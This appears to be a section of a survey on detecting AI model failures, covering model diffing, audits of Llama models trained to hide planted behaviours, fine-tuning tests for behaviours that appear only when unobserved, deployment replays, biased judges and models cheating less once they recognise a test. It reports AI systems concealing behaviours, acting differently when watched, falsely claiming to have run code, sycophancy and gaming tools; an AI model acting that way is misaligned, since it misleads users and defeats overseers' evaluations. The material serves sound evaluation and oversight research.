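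Grading mistakes also make real changes look smaller. Suppose a grader detects the error in 90% of the answers that contain it and wrongly reports it in 5% of the others. True error rates of 0.60 and 0.70 then appear as 0.56 and 0.645, and the number of samples needed to detect the difference rises from about 350 to about 520.

### Comparing the model before and after training

The developer may not know which prompts to test, because the dominant failure may be one that nobody thought to look for, such as a new tendency to give reckless advice. One way to find it is to collect the failures, have a language model briefly describe each one, cluster the descriptions by similarity, and count the failures in each cluster before and after training.

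In *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) apply the same idea to differences between two models. They give both models 1,000 real user prompts and have a third model describe how each pair of responses differs. They then cluster the descriptions, turn each cluster into a hypothesis, and test the hypotheses on 500 other prompts.

The method correctly reported that a Qwen model fine-tuned on risky financial advice gave harmful advice after the fine-tuning. The behaviour appeared in only 3.4% of the test comparisons, but in all of those, using the hypothesis to identify the model gave the right answer. The method failed on a Gemma model fine-tuned to assume that its user was female. It found only side effects, such as shorter answers, because few of the prompts were suited to bringing out the assumption.

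Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026), in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, measured their method's detection rate. They prompted a Gemini model to adopt one of 36 personas and compared its responses with those of the unmodified model. The method groups prompts by topic and proposes one difference per group. A judge scores held-out responses without knowing which model wrote them, and a statistical correction limits the expected share of false findings to 5%.

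For each of the 36, the method identified the persona in all four runs. A run counted as successful if at least one unrelated group of prompts revealed the persona, and on average 65% of the groups did. Such a persona is easy to detect because an explicit instruction changes nearly every response. When Pope and colleagues compared a Llama model before and after editing some of its factual knowledge, only about 41 of 135 proposed differences held up on one set of prompts. After training on reasoning traces, a much larger intervention, 108 of 135 did.

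Comparing logits can reveal changes that never appear in the output. *Diff Mining* (2026) runs the original and fine-tuned models over the same text and ranks tokens by how often their logits are among those that change most. This can expose what a model was fine-tuned on even when the text is unrelated to it. But the token lists need interpretation. Kempf and colleagues tried a related method that looks for tokens where the two models disagree most, and mainly found formatting habits.

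### Automated audits

An auditor may also have only the finished model. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each trained to have one of 14 planted behaviours and then trained not to confess it. An investigator agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned each model and then made ten guesses at its planted behaviour. A run succeeded if any guess was right.

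| Tools available to the investigator | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus transcripts from the auditing tool Petri | 30.9% |
| Chat, plus many varied texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |

The investigator's success depended heavily on how the model had learned the behaviour. With the best tool, the investigator succeeded in more than 80% of runs when the model had learned from documents describing the behaviour. The tool helped much less when the model had learned from demonstrations, which are closer to ordinary fine-tuning data.

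The overall rates also hide differences between behaviours. The investigator found excessive deference to users in 41 of 64 runs with Petri's transcripts, compared with 17 using chat alone. For a behaviour concerning animal welfare, the count fell from 60 with chat alone to 37 with the transcripts.

A clean audit is weak evidence that an error is gone. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 50% chance that a certain failure remains, and the audit would detect it 35.5% of the time and never raise a false alarm. If the audit finds nothing, the chance that the failure remains falls only to 39%. With a 58% detection rate, it falls to 30%.

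Retraining can help a developer detect a suspected behaviour when they can't find a prompt that triggers it. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, fine-tune a small fraction of a model's weights on blatant examples of the behaviour. A model that already has the behaviour in some contexts should learn to show it everywhere more easily than a model that doesn't. The test can't distinguish the two if it trains too few weights, because neither model learns the behaviour, or if it trains all of them, because both do.

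Kane and colleagues planted five behaviours, including sycophancy, in copies of Qwen3-8B so that each appeared only when the prompt suggested that nobody was checking. Ten kinds of prompting attack could not distinguish these models from controls, but fine-tuning 5% of the weights distinguished them for all five behaviours.

They also tested an ordinary open model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, that sometimes claims to have run code when it hasn't. It never did so on their test prompts, but an earlier large search had found prompts that trigger the behaviour. When they trained only 5% of a set of add-on weights, the model showed the behaviour 64% as strongly as when they trained all of them. The figure was zero for angry outbursts and for recommending hard drugs, which the search had not found.

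This is a more controlled version of the relearning test on the sycophantic Qwen3-8B, where the corrected model might just have been recalling examples. That objection applies less to the natural case, because nobody had planted the behaviour. But Kane and colleagues haven't compared the method with others in a realistic audit, and it can't detect a behaviour nobody suspects.

### Replaying real conversations

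Audits can show that a failure exists, but not how often users will encounter it. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues estimate this by taking real ChatGPT conversations, removing the last reply and having a new model write another. If the old model also rewrites those replies, a developer can compare the two models on realistic prompts.

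The forecasts were checked against what happened after release. For types of misbehaviour whose frequency changed by at least half, the method predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 comparable cases, while tests built from prompts that had caused trouble before were right in 7. Predicting exact rates was harder. For GPT-5.4, assuming that nothing had changed did about as well overall as the method.

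The largest miss was for "calculator hacking", in which a model superficially uses a search tool as if it were a calculator. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their large errors to differences between the replay and the real product, such as how tools behave.

Outside researchers can do something similar with WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) replayed about 100,000 of these chats and predicted real failure rates to within a factor of about three on average. Prediction errors were about 37 times as large for failures linked to agentic work as for other failures, presumably because old chats contain little of that work.

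Replays need many samples to catch rare failures. The number needed for a 95% chance of seeing a failure at least once is about three divided by the failure's rate, so a failure that occurs in 0.003% of replies requires about 100,000 samples. OpenAI says its own replays can detect failures as rare as about one in 200,000 messages. A dominant failure mode is usually far more common than that in the situations that trigger it, but those situations may be rare.

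### Judges with the same blind spots

Most of these methods use a language model as the judge, which may share the error it is supposed to detect. The reward models that Fein and colleagues tested often favored answers that agreed with a mistaken user. A judge with that bias would count sycophantic answers as correct, and more samples would make the estimate more precise without removing the bias.

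Sheahan and Carroll checked for a related bias. They used an OpenAI model to judge 15 models from four companies, and they acknowledge that it might favour OpenAI's models. Replacing the judge with o3 reversed only 5 of the 105 pairwise rankings, but o3 is also an OpenAI model, so this doesn't rule out a preference that both judges share. Published results from Petri, which Anthropic developed, are more reassuring because they agreed with Sheahan and Carroll's rankings on 53 of the 55 pairs among the 11 models that both had ranked. For a particular error, the best check is to have people grade a sample of the answers, including some that the judge passed.

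### When a model recognises the test

Models also sometimes infer they are being tested and change their behaviour. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave two of Anthropic's Claude models a task that tempted them to cheat, with and without a line saying the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour.

| Model | Cheating without the line | Cheating with the line |
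|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

Without the line, the newer model cheated 23 points less than the older one. With it, the difference was 46 points, so an obvious test would have made the improvement look twice as large. The result comes from a few days' work on a single task, and peralice calls it very tentative.

Awareness of a test can also make a model look worse. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) found that six models all did worse in safety tests than in comparable real situations. Telling the models that they were being tested made no significant difference, but telling them what the test was for did, and giving a false purpose moved the results in the opposite direction. The line in peralice's experiment hinted at the test's purpose, which may be why it affected Fable 5.2 so strongly.

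Models suspected a test about as rarely in replayed conversations as in real use, so these conversations are less likely to miss an error that a model avoids only when it suspects a test. A developer can also run the same prompts with and without a statement of the test's purpose, both before and after training. If the error becomes less frequent only when the statement is present, the model may have learned when to avoid it and still make it elsewhere.

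OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) combines fixed tests, adversarial audits, and monitoring during training and deployment. Monitoring real use avoids artificial test prompts, but it has to catch the failure as it happens. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make this possible are weakening in the models the institute tests before release.
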